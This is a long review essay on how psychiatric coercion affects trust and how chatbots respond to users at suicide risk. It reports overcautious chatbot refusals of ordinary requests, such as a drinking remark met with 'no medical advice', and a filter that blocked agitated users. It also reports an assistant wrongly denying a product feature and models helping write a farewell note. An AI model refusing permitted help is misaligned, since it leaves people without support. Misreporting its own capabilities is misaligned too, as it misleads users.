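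Those who lost trust tended to describe the hospital as more punitive than therapeutic and the staff as judgmental. Others had more mixed experiences and mentioned indirect benefits, including more support from their families and better access to care. The study had no comparison group, and people with a grievance may be more willing to be interviewed, so "three quarters" is a poor estimate of how common this loss of trust is.

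Aftab, LaGrotta and colleagues asked 62 adults in the Cleveland area how a current or recent psychiatric hospital stay had affected their relationship with their outpatient clinician (*Impact of Psychiatric Hospitalization on Trust, Disclosure and Working Alliance*, 2019). Only 18% had been admitted against their will.

| Since the hospital stay | More | No change | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in their outpatient clinician | 36% | 49% | 15% |
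| Likelihood of disclosing thoughts of harming themselves | 36% | 29% | 36% |
| Likelihood of disclosing thoughts of harming others | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| Likelihood of disclosing that they hear voices | 33% | 44% | 23% |
| Likelihood of disclosing missed medication | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| Likelihood of disclosing alcohol or drug use | 31% | 40% | 29% |

More people gained trust than lost it, but 20 people said they were less likely to disclose thoughts of self-harm, which clinicians need to know about to keep them safe. Only nine people said they trusted their clinician less, so at least 11 of the 20 reported no loss of trust. Perhaps they liked their clinician but didn't want to go back to hospital.

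Patients whose own clinician was involved in the admission were more likely than the others to say their trust had grown. But there were only nine of these patients, and clinicians may get involved more often when they already know the patient well. Patients whom the police had brought in were also more likely to say they would now disclose more, which is hard to explain. The survey made many comparisons in a small sample, so some of the findings are probably due to chance.

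Aftab and colleagues regard their results as close to a best case. Respondents rated their alliance at 4.32 out of 5 on average, and only 6% of patients discharged from the hospital ward completed the survey. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to say they trusted their clinician less (27% vs. 0%), and women were more likely than men to say so (26% vs. 4%).

The same person can feel both gratitude and distrust. In *Backed into a Corner*, a study of involuntary treatment in British Columbia, one participant was thankful for the treatment but added, "I just wish there was a different process". Others felt that staff had treated them like criminals.

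Trust depends on what happens on the ward as well as on the decision to admit someone. Lewis and colleagues surveyed 814 former inpatients for *Institutional Betrayal in Inpatient Psychiatry* (2024). They use "institutional betrayal" to cover hospitals that create conditions where harm is likely, or that play down or ignore patients' reports of harm. Patients in for-profit hospitals were more likely to report it, according to Psychiatric News (2024). Hospitals may therefore be able to prevent some of the loss of trust even when an admission is unavoidable.

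### Breaking confidentiality over suicide risk

No study seems to have followed clients after a therapist told someone else about their suicidal thoughts, so nobody can say how often therapy then ends, continues or improves. The available research is mostly about the earlier decision whether to tell a clinician at all.

Past experience affects that decision. In *A qualitative analysis of suicidal psychiatric inpatients views and expectations*, patients who had told staff about suicidal thoughts described consequences they hadn't wanted. One said, "I've opened up to people in the past and they've used it against me". Another, who had wanted to harm themselves the night before, felt able to talk to a fellow patient but not to the staff, having lost trust in the people with the power to act on what they heard.

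Asking clinicians is less informative about clients with suicidal thoughts than about child abuse reports. *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* reports interviews with 22 clinicians about clients with military connections who conceal suicidal thoughts, but clinicians can describe only the concealment they eventually discovered or suspected.

*The relationship between the therapeutic alliance in psychotherapy and suicidal experiences*, a systematic review, offers some reason for optimism. Suicidal clients may find it harder to form an alliance, particularly on a hospital ward. But in one therapy designed for people who had recently attempted suicide, earlier attempts affected the alliance in the first session and didn't seem to stop it from developing later. Early wariness can apparently fade given more sessions, although these clients were not necessarily recovering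 from a breach of confidence.

### When a crisis line sends help

Of the four cases, a crisis line is the most similar to a chat assistant. The counsellor is usually a stranger, the contact may last a single conversation, and the caller may have wanted only to talk.

Counsellors on the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline try to agree a plan with the caller, but must send help without consent if nothing less intrusive will keep the person alive. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) examined 491 calls in which the counsellor judged the caller to be at imminent risk. According to the counsellors, callers collaborated in keeping themselves safe on 76.4% of these calls, and counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration on 24.6%.

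Such interventions are much rarer among all callers. The administrator of 988, as the line is now called, says about 1% of callers receive involuntary rescues, according to CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* The US Veterans Crisis Line sends help more often. *Psychiatric diagnoses, somatic disorders, and emergency dispatches* counted 27,005 dispatches in 247,340 contacts (10.9%) between 2017 and 2020, including those where the caller didn't object.

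Two studies drew on interviews with 40 veterans who had received an emergency dispatch, possibly the same 40. Denneson, Tompkins and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration and consent in decisions to initiate emergency dispatches for suicide risk*, found that callers often wanted emotional support and were surprised by the suicide risk questions, then by the dispatch. The 35 crisis line staff they also interviewed said they aimed for consent but found it hard to get in a crisis. Both groups described much the same ideal conversation. Obstacles included complicated procedures, uneven training and staff who weren't comfortable calming people down. Suggested changes included telling veterans more about what the line does and changing when and how staff ask about suicide.

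In *Ambivalence About Receiving an Emergency Dispatch Following Crisis Line Contact* (2025), veterans said the line had helped when they had nobody else and may have saved their lives. They also found the police hostile, felt they had lost control over what happened, and said the experience might have kept them from contacting the line again. The study doesn't count how many felt each way. It also couldn't include anyone who had died or who wanted nothing more to do with the service.

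*Behavioral Health Care Use After Initiation of Emergency Dispatches* (Britton, Bohnert and colleagues, 2025) linked the medical records of a much larger group, 217,541 veterans who had contacted the line. After a dispatch, 85.9% of veterans who had used the veterans' mental health service in the previous year used it within a month, as did 62.2% of those who hadn't. So a dispatch doesn't usually cut people off from care. But it also raised the odds of a psychiatric hospital stay, which counts as using care even if the patient was unwilling. A better measure of trust would be whether people call the line again the next time they are suicidal.

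The most reassuring figures in these four cases come from helpers, who reported that 72% of relationships were undisturbed by a child abuse report and that 76.4% of callers collaborated. Trans Lifeline, a hotline that campaigns against sending help without consent, objects in *The Problem With 988* (2024) that research and hotline policy leave out the people who seek help. Trans Lifeline has an interest in the argument, but the pattern in these cases supports its objection.

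### Does a fair process make coercion easier to accept?

If the clinician can't change the decision, how they reach it and carry it out may still matter. Researchers call this procedural justice, which means that people have a say, hear the reasons, are treated with respect, and can believe that the person deciding is neutral and means well. *Perceptions of procedural justice and coercion among forensic psychiatric patients* sets out the strong form of the theory, that satisfaction depends mainly on the process rather than the outcome.

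Suppose a crisis counsellor has decided to send an ambulance, and it will come however they handle the rest of the call. They can announce it and hang up, or they can explain what worried them, ask what the caller fears most about it, and pass on a request that the crew not use sirens.

How coerced patients feel doesn't depend only on their legal status. A 2012 review cited in *Exploring Patients' Feeling of Being Coerced During Psychiatric Hospital Admission* found that about 25% of legally detained patients did not feel coerced into care, while about the same share of voluntary patients did.

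How the decision is made seems to explain part of this. The MacArthur study of perceived coercion, a large American project, found that patients felt less coerced when they were respectfully included in a fair decision. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* describes similar results from later research in ordinary psychiatric settings and in forensic ones, which treat people who have come through the criminal justice system. *Factors Associated with Perceived Coercion in Adults Receiving Psychiatric Care*, a review of the field, cites many more studies with similar findings. But it also includes patients who received information and options and still felt pressured because they had too little time to decide. *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation*, a review of interview studies, found that patients could feel coerced when information was withheld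 or misleading.

Open compulsion may even do less harm than hidden pressure. *Coerced Hospital Admission and Symptom Change*, a study across several centres, found that voluntary patients who had felt coerced into hospital improved less, even after the researchers adjusted for initial symptoms, diagnosis and background. One explanation they offer is that informal pressure damages motivation and the relationship more than a transparent legal procedure does. By analogy, an assistant that declines openly might do less damage than one that quietly steers the user to another topic, though the researchers didn't test this.

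Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, and cause and effect could run the other way. A patient who is furious about being in hospital may say that nobody listened, whatever the staff did. Patients who are calmer on arrival may also get more explanation because staff find them easier to talk to. The link is consistent enough to make explaining decisions and listening to objections sensible, but it doesn't establish how much doing so would reduce coercion. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some patients to have more say than others, and trials of crisis plans come close to doing this.

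### Agreeing on a plan beforehand

A joint crisis plan records what a patient wants to happen in a future psychiatric emergency, when they may be unable to say so clearly. Under the CRIMSON trial protocol (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2010), the patient negotiates the plan with the clinical team while an independent facilitator is present. The team still has the legal power to detain the patient.

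Henderson, Flood and colleagues (2004) ran the first trial, *Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry*, and found less compulsory treatment among patients with a plan. *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment* (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2013) reports a larger trial, CRIMSON, which worked with 64 community mental health teams in England and randomly assigned 569 patients to have a plan or the usual care. All the patients had been in a psychiatric hospital at least once in the previous two years, so making many of the plans would have involved discussing something that had already gone wrong.

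The plans did not significantly reduce compulsory admissions. Of the patients with a plan, 49 (18%) were compulsorily admitted, compared with 56 (20%) of those without one. The odds ratio was 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 1.39, so the data are consistent with anything from a sizeable reduction to a sizeable increase.

The therapeutic relationship did improve, but the effect was small. Patients with a plan scored 1.28 points better on average, on a measure with a standard deviation of 7 to 8. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and it was one of five secondary outcomes that the researchers had predicted would improve. If the plans had no effect and the five outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 23% chance that at least one would reach significance. However, interviews with participants supported the finding, and the first trial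 also reported a better working alliance. Compulsory admissions were about equally common in both groups, so the improvement probably didn't come from clinicians using their powers less.

Perceived coercion, another of the five outcomes, didn't change significantly. That counts against the stronger claims for procedural justice, since a plan is meant to give patients a voice in advance. But the test was imperfect, because many patients didn't get much of a voice. Some sites never fully put the plans into practice, and teams did the planning in routine review meetings that made little use of patients' preferences.

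Clinicians' commitment may explain why the two English trials had different results on compulsory treatment, since a plan does little if the people who will act in the crisis had no real part in making it. According to *Advance decision-making in mental health*, the facilitator in the first trial was a senior nurse whom most of the teams knew, and most clinicians took part in the shared decisions. In CRIMSON the facilitators were less senior, the teams didn't know them, and many clinicians disengaged.

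A Dutch trial, *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits*, had almost the opposite results from CRIMSON. Patients with crisis plans had fewer planned court-ordered admissions, especially when they had written the plan with their clinician, but neither patients nor therapists rated the alliance any higher. Together, the trials modestly support the idea that agreeing on a plan in advance helps the relationship, but they don't consistently show how much.

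Agreeing on a plan also takes some trust to begin with. *The Idea of Not Having to Prove Anything* asked adolescents about a scheme that lets patients admit themselves to hospital for a short stay. Some were reluctant to sign up because staff had assumed the worst of them in the past. People hurt by an earlier intervention may be the least willing to make an agreement, even though they may have the most to gain from it.

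### Which of these could an assistant offer?

An assistant could copy part of a joint crisis plan by explaining early on what will trigger a crisis number or an alert to another person, and by asking who the user would want to hear from. But the developer would still set the terms, and a user can't negotiate them as a patient can with a clinical team. Someone who came for help with a spreadsheet would also have no reason to plan for a crisis.

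Explanation is easier for a language model, which can give a reason, listen to an objection and answer it without rushing. These are the parts of procedural justice supported by the most studies. But the explanation has to be accurate, and after an escalation the assistant may not know who will read the conversation or whether the police will come.

Trust may recover better when the same person returns afterwards, but the evidence is indirect. Most therapists in Weinstein's survey followed up after a child abuse report, and most relationships survived, but the survey had no comparison group of therapists who didn't follow up. *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* reports a trial of letters to veterans who had contacted the crisis line. Among 102,709 veterans, the letters were associated with more use of mental health care but not with fewer suicide attempts, and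 it made no difference whether a clinician or a fellow veteran signed them. The trial doesn't settle whether the same person should return, because it didn't compare a letter from the person who had taken the call with one from a stranger.

A therapist can phone a client the next day, but most assistants have to wait for the user to come back. If the assistant has no memory of the earlier conversation, a user who returns after a night in hospital has to either explain what happened from the beginning or leave it unmentioned.

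## What do chatbots do when a user seems to be at risk?

When someone mentions suicide to a chatbot, a language model writes the reply, but other parts of the product may show a crisis banner or alert a relative. The model may have no record of what those parts did. In recent tests, newer models have rarely given dangerous answers to users in obvious crisis. Their replies more often leave something out, such as an invitation to keep talking or the particular kind of help the person needs.

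### Who or what intervenes

OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, combines several kinds of intervention. Suppose a user has named a sister as an emergency contact and types, "I keep thinking about ending my life."

One way a chatbot can intervene is through its own reply. More than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI teach ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional care, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI also trains the model to refuse requests for instructions on suicide or self-harm and to offer crisis resources instead, so a user can receive a refusal and a referral in the same reply.

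ChatGPT may also show a small box saying "Help is available". According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, the box appears when the company's systems detect content that may relate to distress, and a partner, ThroughLine, supplies helplines for the user's location. The systems can also react to web pages the user views in OpenAI's browser, so the box may appear even when the user hasn't written anything about distress. OpenAI doesn't share the conversation with the crisis line, so a user who calls has to explain their situation again to a stranger.

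The sister can be alerted through an optional feature that OpenAI launched in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user can nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring then detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to get in touch first. A small team of trained people reviews the situation, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they also think the concern may be serious, the sister gets a brief message, without details from the chat, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging her to check in. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can get similar alerts.

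Like a joint crisis plan, this lets the user agree beforehand and choose who will be alerted. But OpenAI decides what counts as serious, and its description doesn't mention telling the user what the reviewers decided. The user in the example could spend an hour or more wondering whether the sister knows. OpenAI also acknowledges that an alert may not reflect exactly what the person is experiencing, so some alerts will be mistaken interventions.

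The feature doesn't replace the emergency services, and OpenAI warns users that a contact may not be able to respond right away. ChatGPT can urge someone to call an ambulance. Police involvement has mainly concerned danger to other people. OpenAI's staff review threats of serious harm to others and may refer extreme cases to the police, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. Some crisis lines, by contrast, send help without the caller's consent.

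A company can also change which model answers or end the chat. In 2025, OpenAI began moving some sensitive conversations to a different model. That year, Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end chats with persistently abusive users, but instructed them not to do so when someone might be at imminent risk.

### When the model has no record of the intervention

A language model works from the text that the developer's software gives it. That text normally includes the conversation so far, but not a box drawn by the app unless the developer adds it. If the user asks, "Why did you put that number up?", the model may have no record that a number appeared. It could then deny that anything happened or make up a reason. OpenAI's help page doesn't say whether the model gets this information.

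In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", which give the model relevant context about risk from earlier messages or conversations. A summary could include the fact that a user had seemed suicidal the day before, but it wouldn't necessarily include the fact that a banner had appeared or that a reviewer had alerted someone.

A model can also be wrong about what the product offers. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports a small test from September in which a producer who had never used ChatGPT set up an account on the phone app and started a voice conversation. Neither the sign-up process nor the assistant mentioned Trusted Contact. When she asked about it, the assistant said it couldn't see such a feature and suggested that she was thinking of another app. After the reporter insisted that the feature belonged to ChatGPT, the assistant corrected itself and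 explained that nobody gets an alert unless users turn the feature on in their settings.

OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work in voice mode. That makes the first answer less strange, although the assistant didn't give it as the reason. In typed conversations, the model "may" suggest setting up a contact if it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress. One conversation can't show how often ChatGPT gets this wrong. It may matter more that nobody told the new user about the feature, which works only if people set it up in advance. ChatGPT hadn't told the reporter, her editor or several other existing users about it either.

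The suicide prevention specialists NPR consulted saw some value in the feature. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University would ideally offer it to all users before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset. Her focus groups of people who had experienced suicidal thoughts had wanted an option like this. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, expected more reluctance from people who had never told anyone about such thoughts, because those seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no figures, so it is unclear how many users have a contact to alert.

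### Fewer invitations to keep talking

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, presented at a 2026 conference, is the most detailed study of whether a model keeps the conversation open. Judd, Vaz and colleagues recruited 40 mental health professionals and three trainees in the United States, most of whom had treated a client with suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the past year. They had the participants test one model, OLMo-2-32b, which anyone can download and inspect.

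The researchers took seven risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour from an earlier meta-analysis:

- a diagnosis of depression
- hopelessness
- stressful life events
- a past stay in a psychiatric hospital
- past suicidal thoughts
- past self-harm without intent to die
- a past suicide attempt

They wrote statements expressing each factor and arranged them in five random orders, one for each fictional client. Participants played the clients and put each statement into their own words. After each of the model's replies, they recorded whether it had named the risk, shown empathy, encouraged the user to seek support, given a specific resource such as a hotline, and invited the user to say more. This produced 829 annotated replies.

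Only 14% of the replies invited the user to continue, and invitations became rarer as users made more disclosures. When the seventh disclosure was about past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8% (95% interval 0.1% to 3.5%), about a sixth of what it was on the first turn. Nearly all the replies showed empathy and encouraged the user to seek support, but only 41% gave a specific resource.

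The model's replies became more likely to name the risk as the conversation went on, so it didn't seem to be getting worse at detecting the danger. By the end, a typical reply was sympathetic and told the user to talk to someone, but didn't ask to hear more. The invented user wrote "So even you won't talk to me" in response to a similar reply.

The replies also depended heavily on what the user disclosed. On the first turn, the model named the risk in an estimated 85% of replies to users who disclosed past self-harm, but only 27% of replies to those who disclosed past suicidal thoughts. It was much more likely to give a specific resource when a user mentioned a suicide attempt than when they mentioned hopelessness.

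Judd and colleagues argue that withdrawing from these conversations could discourage people from seeking help. They cite clinical research in which asking about suicide did not cause suicidal thoughts and may have reduced them. But that research involved human clinicians, and their own study didn't measure how chatbot replies affected anyone. A chatbot that doesn't invite the user to continue also sends a weaker signal of rejection than a therapist who ends the session, because the user can keep typing.

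The design can't separate the effect of more disclosures from the effect of a longer conversation, because every turn added a disclosure and made the conversation longer. Invitations to talk might also have declined in a long chat about something ordinary, such as moving house. Only one participant annotated each reply, and the study used five of the 5,040 possible orders of disclosures. The clients followed a script and moved on to the next disclosure whatever the model wrote, so none of them could object to being sent elsewhere. OLMo-2-32b performed about as well on academic tests as GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model now well behind the best. The study shows that a model can be consistently sympathetic while giving people fewer openings to talk, but the 14% figure shouldn't be applied to current products.

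### Incomplete referrals

A much larger test of newer models found the opposite problem. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study for the company Scale AI, tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and approved a list, for each conversation, of things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. Three language models then judged whether each reply did them, and their verdicts agreed well with clinicians' on a sample of 75 conversations.

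The table gives the weighted share of criteria that the models met. The "best" figures don't all come from the same model.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Direct the user to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
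| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The de-escalation score is more worrying than the low score for disclaimers, which may not matter much because the software that drafted the criteria included disclaimers in every conversation by default.

The finding that drew most attention was that in 35.3% of the crises models recognised, the final reply missed at least one of the resource steps that clinicians had specified for that conversation. A reply could give a hotline number and still count as a failure if it left out another step. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), an article for TIME, made the broader claim that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources.

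Rein and colleagues checked 200 of these cases. The model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. It offered no route in 5.5%, which is about 2% of all recognised crises. In a further 2.5%, the help offered was inadequate for the level of risk. Missing referrals were therefore much rarer than the headline suggests, although incomplete ones were common.

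Some of the incomplete referrals may have been reasonable. The judges scored only the final reply, and in 21% of the checked cases with several turns, the model had offered help earlier but not repeated it at the end. An assistant that gave a helpline number in its first reply and then listened could therefore lose marks, but repeating the number in every reply might be what Muran's coders called "headbanging".

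The models often left out a step even though they could recognise a reply that included it. The researchers asked 22 of them to choose between their own reply and one that met a criterion they had missed. For 85% of the lost marks, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion when shown the criterion, but hadn't judged that reply better without seeing it. In 39% of the cases involving resources, the model's explanation endorsed leaving the step out. The study can't determine whether the models were wrong or the clinicians' lists asked for too much.

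Longer replies also tended to score higher. The top model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across the models, and fell from first to seventh after an adjustment for length. Someone in crisis may not want to read that much. The researchers found only weak evidence that the overall score matches clinicians' judgment of whether a reply is adequate.

Together, the two studies suggest that fixing one problem could make the other worse. Rewarding complete referrals might make a model send people elsewhere more thoroughly, while rewarding open-ended conversation might produce a model that never mentions the crisis line.

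In tests by Rein and colleagues, a content filter stopped one model from replying in 7.5% of its conversations. The filter blocked 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that rewards refusal would count each missing reply as a safe response.

### Hints, and the rest of the product

Models handle open statements about suicide better than hints. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues) tested five models on 2,046 messages. Several generally responded well to explicit disclosures, but all five had trouble with indirect signs of risk and often gave formulaic replies that didn't fit the user's situation. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 300 role plays about suicide that the company Mpathic ran with six leading models. A model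 that misses a hint may leave someone without help, but one that reacts to every hint will intervene by mistake more often.

These tests also don't necessarily show what users see. DistressBench sent its messages to the models through developer interfaces, without the banners and alerts of a consumer app. Transluce, an independent research organisation, compared consumer apps with developer versions in a study published in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants, using privileged access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Apart from the banners, the consumer apps were not generally safer than the developer versions. Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support more often than older ones. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task,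 for example by helping to write a farewell note.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) did find large differences between the two in tests of sycophancy, escalation and the reinforcement of delusions. The studies measured different behaviour, so both results could be right. Either way, a developer needs to test the finished app to find out whether a user who seems at risk will get a kind reply, a banner, both or neither.

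### What the law fixes in advance

Two state laws in the United States now require developers to have a crisis protocol, according to *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a page published by an app company.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots. It defines these broadly as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions such as customer service bots. Companies must have and publish a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York similarly requires AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. In 2025, Illinois prohibited AI systems from providing therapy.

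The California law requires a referral but lets the company decide how to introduce it and whether the conversation continues afterwards. An assistant can explain why the referral appeared, or apologise for how it came across, but the company can't drop the referral even if a user finds it hurtful. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That count won't measure how many people called or closed the chat window.

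## How do people experience a refusal or referral from a chatbot?

People whom a chatbot has refused or referred elsewhere often say they felt misunderstood, blamed or abandoned. A few later decided that the chatbot had been right. Few seem to use the crisis line it recommends, and those at greatest risk are the least keen on being referred to someone else.

### A study of refusals

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of refusals in mental health conversations. It covers both open ("hard") refusals and changes of topic ("soft" refusals).

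In August 2025, 53 people in the United States took part in a survey. Of these, 32 used language models for mental health support and 21 were professionals, from psychiatrists to peer support workers. Participants read scenarios in which a chatbot refused someone, then rated the effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral. The professionals' average rating was 4.07 and the users' was 3.64. Across both groups, the average was 3.49 for the short-term effect (the first few hours) and 4.07 for the long-term effect (days or more).

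People thought these refusals did slight harm at first and roughly none later. The gap between users and professionals is small compared with the spread of answers (standard deviations of 1.92 and 1.70), and with groups of this size it could easily be due to chance. The long-term ratings were predictions about a character in a scenario, not measurements of what happened to real people.

The scenarios were skewed towards bad experiences. The researchers searched Reddit and news sites for words such as "refuse", "deny" and "guardrails", narrowed 2,791 results to 18 incidents, and condensed those into seven scenarios. They acknowledge that people seldom post about a refusal that went well. A more representative sample might have scored higher, though reading about a refusal is also much milder than getting one when upset.

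Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal. The researchers then interviewed six users and ten professionals, but the professionals mostly commented on refusals that other people had received. The first-hand accounts therefore come from a small number of people, nearly all of whom used a chatbot for companionship, coaching or something like therapy. People who only occasionally ask a chatbot a question may mind a refusal much less.

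### From expectations to aftermath

Tang and colleagues divide the experience into five phases. In the first, before any refusal, users form expectations. One man had read newspaper articles about people talking to chatbot characters, and everyone he knew praised their conversations with ChatGPT, so he came to think of it as a friend. When it wouldn't discuss something, he was furious: "how dare you? You're my friend". The professionals blamed the lack of a defined role for the chatbot. One pointed out that the therapy profession took years to settle what a therapist may be to a patient, and did so only after some therapists had abused their patients.

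Developers are partly responsible for these expectations because they train models to sound warm and attentive. Tang and colleagues argue that the same refusal can do more harm when it comes from a chatbot that has encouraged closeness than from one that has been clear about its limits. A test that scores only whether a model refused the right requests would not measure this difference in harm.

In the second phase, something triggers the refusal. Users were especially hurt when the chatbot had misunderstood them. A man over 65 mentioned that a couple of drinks never used to tire him, but now one did. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He hadn't wanted medical advice, and he began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it, since it no longer seemed to be on his side. A woman who used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide was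 thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when it told her that it couldn't break curses.

Both were mistaken interventions, but a correct refusal can also fail to address what the person needs. One professional considered a user who had asked where to find methamphetamine. She could see why the chatbot disengaged, but a clinician would have asked what the person hoped to get from the drug. Perhaps a landlord had offered to waive the rent in exchange for it. An assistant could ask the same question while still refusing to help find the drug.

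The third phase is the refusal message. A disabled woman who used ChatGPT for companionship felt ashamed when it told her that she had brought up something inappropriate, but she came to prefer these hard refusals to soft ones. She thought soft refusals might seem gentler to newcomers, but she found them "camouflaged", with stock phrases hidden in paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation. They made it hard to tell what was going on, and she felt the phrases spoiled the voice she relied on for support. With a hard refusal, she at least knew that something she had typed had triggered the system. Her preference fits the suggestion from research on hospital admission that open compulsion may do less harm than hidden pressure, but she is only one person.

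Whether the refusal was hard or soft, the chatbot's voice often changed suddenly from that of an attentive companion to what one user called a corporate message. Some researchers call the resulting hurt "abrupt refusal secondary harm". Users also tended to take the wording as a judgment on whether they had done something wrong. The professionals worried most about people who already felt hopeless. One expected such a person to conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". The invented user wrote almost the same thing after getting the crisis number.

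Many refusals end with a referral, the fourth phase, and people's reactions depended heavily on whether they could use the help. The man who had been angry with his "friend" later thought that ChatGPT "did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance", and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. The disabled woman was afraid to call 988 because it had checked her location before, and she knew that a call could bring the police to her door. Such visits are rare, but a chatbot that has just refused to talk to her can't easily reassure her. She was also upset when refusals suggested a walk outside, which assumed she was physically able to take one. The man over 65 already knew that he could see a doctor, and felt that the chatbot was treating him like a child.

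In the last phase, users decide what to do about the chatbot. The woman with the prayer moved to Google's Gemini, which couldn't go as deep as she wanted but gave her some guidance. A younger man, whom ChatGPT had refused to help during an online argument, decided it was only a machine trying to be safe. He added, "But I still felt like nobody could help me." If he had typed only that it was a machine trying to be safe, an observer might have counted the rupture as repaired.

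The professionals noticed that chatbots had no way to repair the relationship at this point. One said that when a therapist has to escalate a client's suicidal intent, the client often gets upset and may say they won't disclose anything again in case the therapist calls the police. The therapist can then draw on their existing relationship to try to rebuild trust. The professional doubted that an AI could do the same, but the study didn't test whether one could.

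### The case for referring anyway

Most of the professionals still wanted chatbots to refer people in crisis to human help, citing the clinical principle of doing no harm. Nobody can predict exactly what a model will write or how a distressed person will take it, and a model can't observe someone's mood as a clinician in the same room can. One professional conceded that a bare crisis number could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". Another replied, in effect, that people might misinterpret any response, so the safest is a referral to a trained human.

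This argument is strongest when the referral puts the user in touch with a person. If hardly anyone calls, most users feel dismissed without getting the help. A referral could still be useful later. In *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, an interview study, 11 of 15 users of digital mental health tools had received emergency numbers. One had used them once or twice when troubled at night, while another thought they felt like "boilerplate".

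Users who had found the tool helpful generally welcomed the crisis line numbers, while those frustrated with it found them insincere. In other accounts, people were hurt when a chatbot refused to continue because they had felt close to it. The reactions may differ because the tool kept offering its usual support alongside the crisis line. People who like a tool may also rate everything about it more kindly.

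### Do people use the help?

Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, interviewed 16 mental health experts and collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Of the 53 adults, 79.2% were satisfied with the conversation they described, and 60% then took a step the researchers considered positive: 22% tried a coping skill, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer.

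No one reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person, frustrated that "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", eventually went to sleep.

That result is less damning than it sounds. The participants had all used chatbots in a crisis, and each described one memorable occasion. Only four of the 53 said they had been actively suicidal, so many may not have needed a crisis line. But the reasons people gave for choosing a chatbot suggest why they might not want to talk to a person on a helpline. A third were afraid that other people would judge them, and about a quarter didn't want to burden anyone.

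*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey of 202 American adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used a chatbot for emotional support. A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of them at some point, and 97.9% of these people endorsed the practice. Elsewhere, the paper reports outright approval of 72% to 87% for a group of behaviours that includes referrals. The 97.9% may include people who answered that it depends on the situation.

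People may approve of a referral without following it. Those whose chatbots suggested professional support more often were not clearly more likely to report contacting a professional afterwards (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association; 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer had a clearer association with contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49). These suggestions were also more strongly associated with contacting a professional than professional referrals were.

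It may therefore be better for a chatbot to ask who the user could talk to than to repeat a phone number. But the survey took place at one point in time and relied on respondents' memory, so the support users already had could explain the result instead. A user who mentions a supportive sister gives the chatbot a reason to suggest calling her, and is also more likely to have someone to call. Many respondents had little use for a general referral because 71.3% were already in therapy or on psychiatric medication.

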